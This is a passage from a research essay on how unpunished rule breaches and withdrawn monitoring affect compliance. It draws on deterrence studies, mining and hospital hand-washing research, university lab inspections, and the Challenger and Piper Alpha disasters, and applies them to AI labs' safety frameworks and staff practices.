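An ignored breach could weaken felt obligation, which the compliance condition treats as fixed. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) argues that people obey an authority mainly when they think it is legitimate, and that this perception depends on whether the authority makes and applies rules fairly. He reports that legitimacy generally influences compliance more than fear of punishment does. In one study he cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. Tyler has spent much of his career developing the legitimacy theory, but other researchers' reviews also find that perceived risk has a weak effect.

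If Tyler is right, the model leaves out much of the damage done when leaders waive a rule for themselves. An engineer might lose respect for the rule as well as her fear of punishment. If someone were later fired for breaking it, her fear could return without her respect, and she would then follow the rule only where she expected someone to notice. Punishment can also weaken people's sense of duty by leading them to treat a moral question as a calculation, although Tyler thinks authorities can avoid this if they use fair procedures.

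The model also leaves out habit. People who have done an access review every month for years probably don't recalculate the odds of being caught each time, so they may keep complying after they stop believing that anyone checks. Studies of workplaces after monitoring ended can test this. Habit could also slow the recovery of compliance once people get used to skipping the review. Professional conscience could even reverse the model's prediction for people who respond to a breach by taking more care.

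### Does one punishment restore belief?

Studies of offenders suggest that a visible punishment may have a smaller effect than the model predicts. The model's most optimistic prediction is that one punishment almost repairs the damage from three ignored breaches, raising the perceived chance of being caught from 18% to 48% in the illustration. Anwar and Loughran estimated that people arrested after committing one crime raised their perceived chance of being caught by only 6.3% compared with those who got away with it. More experienced offenders reacted even less, apparently because they already had a firm idea of the risk.

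Small changes in perceived risk may also have no effect on behaviour. Among the young offenders studied by Loughran and colleagues, higher perceived risk was associated with less crime only above about 30%. If the same threshold applied to the engineer, raising her estimate from 18% to 24% would have no effect. However, teenagers with serious criminal records are a poor guide to how engineers behave, and engineers who have seen few punishments might raise their estimates much more after seeing one.

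Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee a quick recovery either. The engineer recovers quickly because she considers only two possibilities, a live rule and a dead one. The agents in the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimated a proportion instead. An employee who learned that way, starting from an equally unsure estimate of 60%, would expect punishment 24% of the time after three ignored breaches. One visible punishment would then raise her estimate to only 37%.

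Even a large recovery might not last. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until the public realised that the risk of being caught was still low. Offending then returned to its old level. A lab could test the prediction by regularly asking staff how likely they think a breach is to have consequences, then checking how far their answers moved after an event like the dismissals of lab staff in October 2026 and whether they moved back.

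## What happens in workplaces when violations are tolerated or checks stop?

Compliance usually falls when an organisation stops checking, and in one large study of hospital hand-washing it ended up slightly below where it had started. It is less clear whether tolerating violations leads people to commit more of them, because most research on tolerance records what employees believe or expect rather than what they do.

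### A rule that nobody took seriously

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner described the classic case, an American gypsum plant that his team studied from 1948 to 1951, in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954). The plant had a no-smoking rule, but people recognised it only when the safety inspector visited (Burawoy, 1982, *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*). Gouldner called this pattern "mock bureaucracy". Such rules usually come from outside and mean nothing to managers or workers, according to Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*. The smoking ban was therefore symbolic as well as visibly unenforced.

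Workers at Gouldner's plant ignored the smoking ban, apparently without concluding that safety rules in general were a sham. Managers and workers had agreed on the other safety rules together, and Gouldner used those rules as his example of "representative bureaucracy", in which both sides believe in a rule and expect each other to follow it. The case seems to count against the idea that one ignored rule undermines the rest, but Gouldner wasn't testing for spillover. Burawoy also objects that Gouldner built whole types of bureaucracy out of isolated rules, so his labels don't reliably show how closely workers followed each one.

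Workers can also come to feel entitled to leniency. In 1948 a new manager, whom Gouldner calls Peel, took over from a lenient predecessor and brought in new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. The miners who supplied the plant successfully resisted his rule against absenteeism. The workers later went on a wildcat strike, which Gouldner blamed partly on the loss of the old leniency. Burawoy doubts that the change of manager explains so much. The company was installing $1.5 million of new machinery and facing stiffer competition at the time, and none of the five previous changes of manager had threatened the leniency.

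Nobody at the plant seems to have thought the smoking ban mattered. Hynes and Prasad (1997), in *Patterns of 'Mock Bureaucracy' in Mining Disasters*, applied Gouldner's term "mock bureaucracy" to mines where people openly broke safety rules that protected their lives. Coal miners' accounts help explain how people come to tolerate such violations.

### Under unsupported roof

After coal miners cut into a seam, nobody is supposed to go beyond the last row of roof bolts until they have bolted the new stretch of roof. Roof falls killed 50 American coal miners and injured more than 5,000 between 1992 and 1996. About half of all miners killed by roof falls are under unsupported roof at the time. In *The Challenge of Enforcing Safety Rules in Remote Hazardous Work Areas*, Peters reports interviews with 268 miners and 29 first-line supervisors at six companies about why people go there anyway.

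Almost every miner knew that the company prohibited going under unsupported roof, but hardly any could say with confidence how it would respond to repeat violations. About 90% thought their supervisor would say something if he saw them there. Only 53% thought he would report them if he saw them there twice in a week, while 25% thought this unlikely and 22% had no idea. Yet about 70% said that a supervisor should go beyond a verbal warning the second time.

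Peters suggests that the gap between 53% and 70% may arise because people tend to blame their own lapses on circumstances and other people's on carelessness. A miner may therefore assume that his supervisor would excuse him but not a coworker. The gap could also be evidence of lenient supervisors, but most miners described theirs as very concerned about safety. If Peters is right, employees may underestimate their own risk of punishment even where managers are fairly strict.

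The answers bear on safety climate, employees' shared perception of how much safety counts when it competes with other goals. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about how managers behave, for instance when work falls behind schedule. They then average the responses within each team and check that teammates agree, since the perception must be shared to count as a climate. Peters used no such questionnaire, but most crews lacked this agreement. Miners who had worked under the same supervisor for a long time often had very different ideas of what he would do.

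Peters also asked the supervisors why people in their position sometimes ignore a miner under unsupported roof:

| Suggested reason | Supervisors who agreed |
|---|---|
| They are too busy with production | 73% |
| They sometimes go there themselves and would seem to have a double standard | 65% |
| They think the miner is very unlikely to be hurt | 46% |
| They expect a reprimand to make the miner hostile | 46% |
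| They think the union would object to discipline | 41% |
| They have tried talking to people, who didn't listen | 35% |
| They think the miner knows the risk he is taking | 31% |
| They doubt that management would back them | 26% |

Agreement with the top two reasons was weak, averaging 3.08 and 2.96 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree). Still, the double standard matters because it means a breach can weaken enforcement without changing what anyone believes about the rule. A supervisor who has gone under the roof himself finds it awkward to stop others, and several miners said that supervisors went under it more than anyone else in the crew. One supervisor had an honourable motive, since he did such jobs himself rather than send anyone else, but his crew would still have seen him break the rule. A team leader in an AI lab who has skipped an access review might likewise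 be reluctant to report an engineer for skipping one, though nobody has tested this.

Peters warns that unchecked violations tend to grow more frequent and more serious. The interviews provide no evidence for this, because he didn't count violations or compare crews under strict and lenient supervisors. A one-time survey might find more violations under lenient supervisors, but it wouldn't show that leniency caused them. The crew could have worn the supervisor down. A third of supervisors blamed miners for not listening, which seems to suggest this happens. Pressure to produce coal could also cause both the leniency and the violations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow crews over time, or change how some supervisors respond but not others.

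### A compliance programme for show

The supervisors in the mines ignored breaches of a rule that their companies apparently meant. In decoupling, a company adopts a formal policy while daily practice carries on without it. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services firm where deceptive selling had become widespread, and proposed the following sequence:

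1. The firm adopted a compliance programme but kept it separate from its core business.
2. The programme created what they call a "legitimacy facade", an appearance of propriety with little behind it.
3. Behind the facade, misconduct became an established way of working.
4. The firm then lost its legitimacy with outsiders.

This differs from the idea that people learn from unpunished breaches, because here the programme itself does some of the harm. Its appearance of propriety lets misconduct become routine, so a firm with an empty programme could end up worse than a firm with none. In an AI lab, a published safety framework might reassure engineers as well as the public, so that each engineer assumes somebody else is checking.

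One case can't establish any of this, and MacLean and Behnam present their work as building a theory. They chose a firm where misconduct was already widespread. A firm with an equally hollow programme but honest salespeople would be much less likely to attract a case study, so nobody knows how often decoupling leads to misconduct.

MacLean, Litzky and Holderness (2015), in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, looked for the pattern more widely, among 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where companies had decoupled their ethics programmes from everyday practice, employees perceived the programmes' legitimacy differently, as the theory predicted. Decoupling was also associated with cynicism about the organisation, unethical behaviour and a sense that the employer had broken the unwritten promises employees believed it had made to them (the "psychological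 contract").

These findings are correlations among survey answers, so they don't establish what causes what. A hollow programme may make employees feel cheated, then cynical, then willing to cheat, which would fit Tyler's theory that compliance depends on legitimacy. But employees who are already cynical may be quicker to call a programme hollow, and intense pressure to sell could make managers neglect the programme and staff cut corners at the same time.

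### Hand-washing with a badge on

The evidence about checks is much better, because hospitals have monitored hand cleaning electronically. Caregivers are supposed to clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room, but they often don't. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,200 caregivers who wore radio badges in 71 units at 42 American hospitals over three and a half years. Sensors recorded when caregivers entered a room and whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser, and managers received each person's results. The data cover more than 20 million occasions when a caregiver should have cleaned their hands.

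Hand-washing compliance averaged about 40% before the RFID system was switched on and rose to about 55% afterward, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports the effect as dispenser use, which rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day at launch.

Monitoring almost certainly caused most of this rise. The units started monitoring at different times over three years, which separates the effect of the badges from general trends or a public campaign (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015, conference summary). Workers without badges also showed no change. Compliance rose in 55 of the 71 units, though, and it rose most where it had already been higher. Staats and colleagues attribute this to stronger social norms, so monitoring seems to have worked more by reinforcing an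 existing commitment to hand-washing than by making up for a lack of one.

Watching people also has an immediate effect, as a smaller study in a São Paulo intensive care unit illustrates. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers recorded compliance of 56% and 65% in two phases, while an electronic counter running around the clock recorded 40% when no observer was present. The difference is large, though part of it may come from the hours covered, since the counter also ran when observers weren't in the unit.

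The badges didn't enforce anything by themselves, and Staats and colleagues had no data on how managers used the results, so they can't say whether caregivers feared discipline, appreciated the reminder or noticed that their managers cared. Compliance kept rising until about the twentieth month and then slipped, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. At that rate, it would have taken ten years to fall to its level before the badges. The missing data also leave the cause of the decline unclear. Caregivers may have gradually learned that nothing happened to people with poor results, as the model of belief updating would predict, or they may just have got used to the badges.

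A decline is not inevitable either. *Implementation of the World Health Organization hand hygiene improvement strategy* tracked compliance in one hospital's critical care units during a campaign. Overall compliance rose from 67% to 81%, then dropped to 59% before recovering to 65%. Over the whole period, compliance rose from 39% to 81% in the intensive care unit but fell from 70% to 53% in the burns unit.

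### When the badges came off

RFID Journal reports that twelve units at nine hospitals stopped using the badges, although the conference summary by Staats and colleagues puts the number at nine units. Some of these hospitals kept counting dispenser use, so the researchers could measure what happened next. In the hospitals that stopped, compliance had been about 46% before the badges, and it fell to about 44% after they were gone. UCLA Anderson Review reports a larger drop in dispenser use, from 35 times per bed per day before monitoring to 28.4 after it ended. But it also gives 28.4 as the figure for the whole study before monitoring began, so one of the two may be a mistake. On either measure, the gains from monitoring had disappeared.

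Hospitals chose to stop using the badges, so the result could reflect whatever made them stop. The usual reason was money. RFID Journal reports that hospitals typically gave up the system after a year, when budgets tended to run out, which suggests that they weren't reacting to a fall in hand-washing that had already begun. Compliance was also generally still rising after a year in the units that kept their badges, so the hospitals that stopped weren't just showing a decline that the others would soon have shown too.

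Other biases are harder to dismiss. A hospital short of money may also have cut staff, and rushed nurses wash their hands less. Its managers may already have been losing interest in hygiene, which could have led to both the cancelled contract and the fall in compliance. The starting level of 46% is also uncertain because it rests on a few weeks of data from sensors that were already in place. If staff noticed the sensors and took more care, the true level was lower, which could easily account for a difference of two percentage points. Finally, all the data came from Proventix, which sold the system and had an obvious interest in showing that customers shouldn't cancel. The researchers did their own analysis but never visited the hospitals.

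Withdrawing the badges probably caused compliance to fall from its monitored level. The claim that it fell *below* its level before monitoring, which attracted most of the attention, is much less certain.

If compliance did fall below its level before monitoring, there are at least two explanations. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, favours "crowding out" in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. On this view, caregivers had washed their hands partly out of concern for patients, monitoring replaced that motive with worry about penalties, and neither motive was left when monitoring ended. She adds that the team had no data on the psychology. The other possibility, mentioned in RFID Journal, is that staff took the removal of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared. Both explanations imply that starting a check and then dropping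 it can be worse than never having it. A frank announcement that the money had run out should have limited the damage if staff were reading the removal as a signal, but it would do little to restore a motive that monitoring had displaced.

For an AI lab, the withdrawal result matters most for monitoring that is expensive to run. A lab that added monitoring after an incident and switched it off a year later to save computing power would be doing roughly what these hospitals did. Its engineers would probably become less careful than they were while the monitoring was running, but we can only guess whether they would be less careful than before the incident.

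### Does habit carry people through?

The badge study offers little support for the idea that a year of monitored hand-washing forms a habit that keeps compliance up after the checks stop. *Simple Actions, Complex Habits* (Steiny Wellsjo, 2021) helps explain why, using electronic records covering 13,606 workers at 32 hospitals and 123 million occasions when they should have washed their hands.

She distinguishes people who wash their hands automatically from people who have to remember, which takes attention and is harder when they are tired. Compliance fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points over a 12-hour shift, but the drop was 43% smaller among the most reliable washers, as one would expect if they were acting from habit. Changes in routine easily disrupted those habits, though. Compliance was 3.0 points lower on days when workers covered a shift in another department and 1.4 points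 lower when they returned from a long break, and the most reliable washers were affected at least as much as the rest. People were also more likely to wash in rooms they had visited more often.

On this evidence, habits are real but tied to particular surroundings. They can keep a routine going when people are tired, but not necessarily when those surroundings change. Steiny Wellsjo didn't study what happens when monitoring ends, so it is only a conjecture that the badge had become part of the cue and that removing it disrupted the habit. AI labs often change their tools and reorganise their teams, which would give such habits less time to form.

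In an earlier study by Dai, Staats and their colleagues, described by UCLA Anderson Review, more than 4,000 caregivers at 35 hospitals washed their hands 43% of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end. The rule and its enforcement stayed the same throughout the shift. Tiredness alone can therefore lower compliance by several times the two-point difference between the hospitals' starting level and their level after the badges were withdrawn. Before a release at an AI lab, exhaustion could add to the effect of time pressure and be mistaken for a loss of faith in the rules.

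### Laboratories where rank protects

Unlike nurses, who have little power to refuse a badge, scientists who run university laboratories have a good deal of power to ignore a safety inspector. That makes them the closest available comparison to senior researchers at an AI company. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) analysed inspection records from 236 laboratories at a large American research university between 2006 and 2010, and 105 interviews with its safety staff. Inspectors visited twice a year and sent their findings to the principal investigator, the scientist in charge, who was supposed to fix the problems. They recorded 5,057 violations, or about 6.6 per laboratory per year, ranging from untidiness to mishandled chemical waste and missing safety glasses.

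Laboratories run by tenured scientists had about 2.3 more violations a year than the others, and the gap widened to 2.9 after Basbug and colleagues adjusted for publications, laboratory size, department and other characteristics. When they also adjusted for research funding, the estimated gap became slightly negative and far too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Funding did predict violations, and their estimate implies that a scientist with twice as much funding would have roughly half a violation more each year. Funding therefore seems to predict violations better than tenure does, although the two go together and are hard to separate.

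Rich laboratories might differ from poor ones in many other ways, so Basbug and colleagues also compared each laboratory with itself in different years. Violations tended to rise with funding, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. The pattern was clearer when they grouped laboratories by funding rank. Laboratories in the top 5% had 5.6 more violations than those below the median, again allowing for fixed differences between laboratories.

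Growth, rather than arrogance, may explain the violations. A laboratory that wins a large grant buys chemicals, hires students and starts new experiments, so an inspector has more to find. The comparisons within laboratories adjusted for the number of publications but not for the number of people, so they don't establish that power makes scientists careless. They do show that twice-yearly inspections with written feedback failed to offset the effect of funding, whatever the mechanism.

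The interviews offer evidence that power affected compliance. Safety staff described eminent scientists who denied that the rules were relevant to them, disputed the findings, or delegated the repairs to students or technicians and took no further interest. One scientist's laboratory had the same findings for several years. When a departmental committee finally intervened, he said he had kept receiving the findings but "didn't think they were important". He improved somewhat after that, though the laboratory still needed prodding. The inspectors' junior status made their work harder. One inspector provoked outrage when he emailed his findings to a scientist under his own name, because he wasn't a member of the faculty.

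These accounts come from the inspectors, and the scientists might describe the events differently. Basbug and colleagues also stress that the persistent offenders were a small part of the faculty. But the interviews contain the most direct evidence in this literature of non-compliance passing from one person to others. A coordinator said that students in some laboratories would have been happy to get involved in safety but found it difficult because their supervisors weren't supportive. On that account, the students lacked the time or authority to follow the rules without their supervisors' help, and hadn't decided that the rules were optional. If the same thing happened in an AI lab, it would look from the outside as if engineers had stopped believing in the rules, but telling them that the rules were serious wouldn't fix it.

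Inspecting without following up can have severe consequences. Basbug and colleagues begin with Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who died after a chemical fire in December 2008. She wasn't wearing a lab coat. Two months earlier, university inspectors had reported that people in the laboratory were working without them, but the inspectors did not return to check whether anything had changed.

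Scientists follow some rules more strictly than others. Basbug and colleagues cite earlier work by Evans and Silbey, who distinguished dangers to people's bodies, to the environment, to the experiments themselves and to trust among colleagues. Researchers always followed the legal rules when all four were at stake, and decided case by case when only some were. If AI researchers are similar, they should follow controls against model theft fairly well, because theft would hurt their own work. They would be more likely to neglect rules that slow an experiment down to protect strangers. That is an inference from chemistry and biology laboratories, and Basbug and colleagues caution that private research firms may differ even from the university they studied. AI companies don't grant tenure, and they can build some of their rules into software so that researchers can't ignore them.

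The university also sent a third letter to laboratories that repeatedly failed inspections, threatening to close them until they fixed the problems. Safety staff said this letter always worked. But Basbug and colleagues searched the records and found that the university had closed laboratories only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud, never for safety violations. This suggests that people don't judge a threat purely by how often they have seen it carried out.

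One explanation is that scientists had good reason to ignore the first two letters, because they had seen colleagues do so without consequence, but nobody had ever ignored the third and gotten away with it. The closures for fraud also proved that the university could shut a laboratory. A postscript to the third letter added that if the university halted the work, federal law required it to tell the agencies funding it, which would have worried any scientist who depended on grants.

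## How did waived rules and routine sign-offs contribute to past disasters?

Waived rules and routine sign-offs contributed to two disasters by letting dangerous work go ahead when checks should have stopped it. NASA waived a launch constraint on the space shuttle for six flights in a row before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988, operators started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing, because the permit system had become a formality. Only the Piper Alpha staff seem to have routinely seen a safety rule broken, and neither case establishes that one broken rule led people to break others.

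### A stop rule waived six times

Engineers built each of the shuttle's two booster rockets from segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. They expected no hot gas to reach the rings, and the second ring was a backup for the first. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure built up. Its design rules required a backup, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. This account comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission. Two NASA managers told its investigators that officials had approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

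In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first O-ring had never sealed, and gas had started to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, a problem this serious constrained launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy also had the power to waive the constraint, and he did so for every flight that followed. Five of the next six came back with signs of heat or damage:

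| Flight | Launch date | What engineers found on the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat in a nozzle joint |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | Nothing unusual |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint, and gas past the first ring in two field joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and a field joint |

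By the seventh flight, the constraint had dropped out of the tracking system. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, drafted the request even though his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the chairman of the Rogers Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it explained why nobody raised the constraint in the reviews before Challenger's launch. That can't be the whole explanation, because the commission dates the main review to 15 January, eight days before the entry. The commission also found no mention of the constraint in the briefings for earlier flights.

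On the night of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's management reversed the recommendation. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off the next morning. A field joint, which connects two segments of the booster, leaked, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. Mulloy's constraint concerned the nozzle joints, and the record tracking field-joint erosion listed no similar constraint. But enforcing Mulloy's constraint would still have grounded the whole shuttle.

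### Breaking the rule or moving the standard

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". The sociologist Diane Vaughan also began by assuming misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recounts discovering, thirteen months into her research, that the supposed violations she had chosen to study followed NASA's own rules. A launch constraint required an extra review. The commissioners had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after that review.

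Her term, the normalization of deviance, is narrower than its popular use suggests. The deviance was technical, in that the O-rings did not behave as their designers had expected. After each surprise, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and redefined it as an acceptable risk. After a safe flight, that decision became a precedent. People followed procedure throughout, but the standard they applied became looser.

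The measurements in the Rogers Commission's report illustrate the process. At first, no erosion was acceptable. After a damaged flight in February 1984, engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so they judged it safe to fly. The nozzle ring they examined in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches. They concluded that the leak test had been too weak to reveal a faulty seal, so they raised the test pressure and kept flying. Yet they knew that higher test pressure could blow holes in the protective putty and expose the rings to hot gas. The share of flights with nozzle-ring damage had already risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in pressure, and it reached 88% after this one.

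According to Vaughan, NASA's staff came to believe that O-ring erosion was harmless, which is different from learning that nobody enforces the rules. They had good evidence that NASA would halt flights it considered dangerous. *System Effects* notes that NASA always did so for problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. The booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had once caused a two-month delay.

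Vaughan is persuasive about the waiver procedure, but she goes too far in calling the whole episode "conformity". NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's management, and the Rogers Commission found that the responsible officials above Mulloy did not know about this constraint or its six waivers. Not everyone had lowered their standards, either. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. He later objected that Vaughan made the engineers "sound like puppets".

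The secrecy also limits what we can learn from Challenger about visibly unenforced rules. Thiokol's witnesses said they hadn't known that a formal constraint existed, although company letters cited the record that contained it. People who didn't know about the rule couldn't have lost respect for it by watching Mulloy waive it. The case is better evidence of a weakness in the rule's design, since one manager could both impose the constraint and lift it without his superiors finding out. An AI lab's stop rule could have the same weakness.

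### Permits that nobody read

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform operated by the oil company Occidental. Maintenance workers there needed a written permit for each job, so that one job would not endanger another. On 6 July 1988, staff took pump A, one of two pumps, out of service for maintenance. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, workers under a separate permit also removed the pump's pressure relief valve and almost certainly covered the opening with a metal plate, which nobody tested for leaks.

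No crane was free to put the valve back at the end of the day shift. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the maintenance supervisor took the permit to the control room, found the staff deep in conversation and left the permit there without discussing it. The outgoing shift told the incoming one about the work on the pump but not about the valve, which wasn't in the logs either, according to *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from CCPS, an American process safety organisation.

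Pump B stopped at about 9.45 that evening and wouldn't restart, so the operators turned to pump A. The missing valve was on another level, out of sight, and the way staff organised the permits gave them no warning. Flammable gas escaped through the plate and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people.

The failure that evening was part of a pattern. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that workers left signatures off permits, failed to cross-reference related jobs and didn't inspect work sites. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* repeats his judgement that they "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure. Some workers also knew about continuing problems with handovers and logs. Managers did not, because they took the absence of complaints to mean that the permit system worked, as Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported from the inquiry. An AI lab's release approval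 could become a formality in the same way if its leaders only checked that the forms were submitted.

Gross deficiencies in the platform's permit procedures remained despite an earlier death there and a prosecution, according to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*. The minister who presented Cullen's report to Parliament confirmed that government inspectors had found faults for which a court convicted Occidental (Hansard, 1990). But convicting a company gives a worker little reason to expect trouble over an unsigned permit. He would have much more reason to expect it if his supervisor sent the permit back.

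### Did practice drift?

Scott Snook, an American army officer and organisational scholar, offered a rival to Vaughan's account in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook blamed "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each group adapts the rules to its own daily work without deciding to abandon them, and the shortcuts succeed because the groups seldom depend closely on each other. This becomes dangerous on the rare occasions when they do, and each group assumes that the others are still following the written procedure.

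Drift describes the last hours of Piper Alpha much better than it describes Challenger, where managers and engineers made formal decisions, with calculations, in scheduled meetings. On Piper Alpha, leaving a permit without discussing it probably caused no trouble on most evenings, when nobody needed the equipment before the job was finished. It became deadly when pump B failed and the night shift needed to know what the day shift had done.

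Cullen's word "knowingly" suggests that drift is only part of the explanation, though. People whose practice has drifted may no longer notice that it breaks the rule, but these workers apparently did notice. Convenient habits may have developed first, and later arrivals may have seen that they broke the rules but followed them anyway because everyone else did. An investigator would need old permits to test this, checking when the signatures began to disappear and whether supervisors objected.

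Piper Alpha is therefore the closer match to a visibly unenforced rule. The neglect may also have extended beyond permits. In the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), a survivor says that there was nobody to sign an isolation permit and that the rules on a pressurised door were habitually ignored. Workers could have learned from one neglected rule that none of the rules mattered, and so let others lapse. But Cullen also found that Occidental trained people badly and supervised safety poorly, which could have weakened all the rules at once without any such learning.

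### Reading disasters backwards

Investigators study these cases because people died, so waivers may look more dangerous than they are. Every shuttle mission flew with some anomaly NASA had accepted, and nearly all returned safely. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, said in an anniversary speech that he was struck by how often warning signs had preceded major accidents. To judge how well those signs predict accidents, one would also have to count them on platforms that never had one.

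Hindsight can distort the evidence inside a single case as well. Vaughan points out that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference before Challenger's launch, but the Rogers Commission called only the seven who had opposed it. The commissioners were also shocked to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts because they hadn't looked at the charts for other parts, where the phrase was routine. But Vaughan wrongly accuses the Commission of misreporting a 1977 memo. She says it claimed the memo's author had called the joint's design "unacceptable", when he had applied the word to making "no change". The Commission's chapter on the history of the joint describes the memo correctly.

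NASA's managers had made a similar mistake. The night before the launch, they compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings, left out the undamaged flights, and saw no pattern. When all the flights are included, field joints showed damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Researchers measuring the danger of waivers would likewise need to include the harmless ones. No study found so far does this for launch constraints or work permits.

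The disasters therefore can't show how often a waiver leads to catastrophe. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, the investigators, whose staff included Vaughan, found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way. But that case also attracted attention because it ended badly, so it doesn't settle the question.

The causal steps within each case hold despite the objection. The shuttle would not have exploded that morning if it had been grounded, and the operators would have had a compelling reason not to start the pump if they had known about the missing valve. Boisjoly wrote down his fear six months before the accident, so it was not a product of hindsight.

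A run of harmless waivers is weak evidence that waiving is safe. Suppose each of the six waived flights had carried a 10% chance of disaster, far more than anyone at NASA would have accepted. There would still have been a 53% chance that all six returned safely.

### Known weaknesses in AI products

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies that keep selling products with known security weaknesses. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, welcomed the essay and wondered whether anyone would care before the weaknesses caused serious economic harm. The comparison is a fair warning against treating a lack of disasters as proof of safety, but it fits Vaughan's theory less closely, because Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols and getting away with it, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied mostly followed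 theirs. A closer parallel would be a company that formally assessed a weakness, set a limit on how much of it to accept, and raised the limit each time a product came through unharmed.

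## Have AI companies followed their published safety frameworks?

AI companies have followed parts of their safety frameworks, sometimes to their considerable disadvantage. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have broken a numerical limit about a week after publishing it. Critics also accuse OpenAI and Google of departing from their frameworks, but those accusations are harder to judge because they depend on disputed wording or on tests that outsiders haven't seen.

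Investigators of the Challenger and Piper Alpha disasters could question witnesses and read internal records. People outside an AI lab mostly have to compare its promises with what it later publishes. This works well for finding missing documents and exceeded limits, but poorly for finding skipped tests.

### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that 16 companies made from July 2023 onwards, before most labs had a safety framework. The commitments cover much of the same ground as the frameworks, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on risks. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%,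 and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

Companies scored an average of 17% on securing model weights, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The score was based on whether a company had documented its cybersecurity for weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could get access.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Companies have obvious reasons not to disclose how they catch disloyal employees, and some signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies neglected security, but good evidence that outsiders couldn't check. High scores may overstate compliance, because a company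 could earn a point by documenting a practice, and documents can't show whether staff followed it in the week before a launch.

OpenAI scored highest in the study and has also faced repeated accusations of breaking its framework. Both can be true, since critics have more to compare when a company publishes detailed rules and long safety reports.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies promised, so a company with a low score may still have done everything it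 said it would.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. They conclude that outsiders often can't determine whether a company has kept such commitments.

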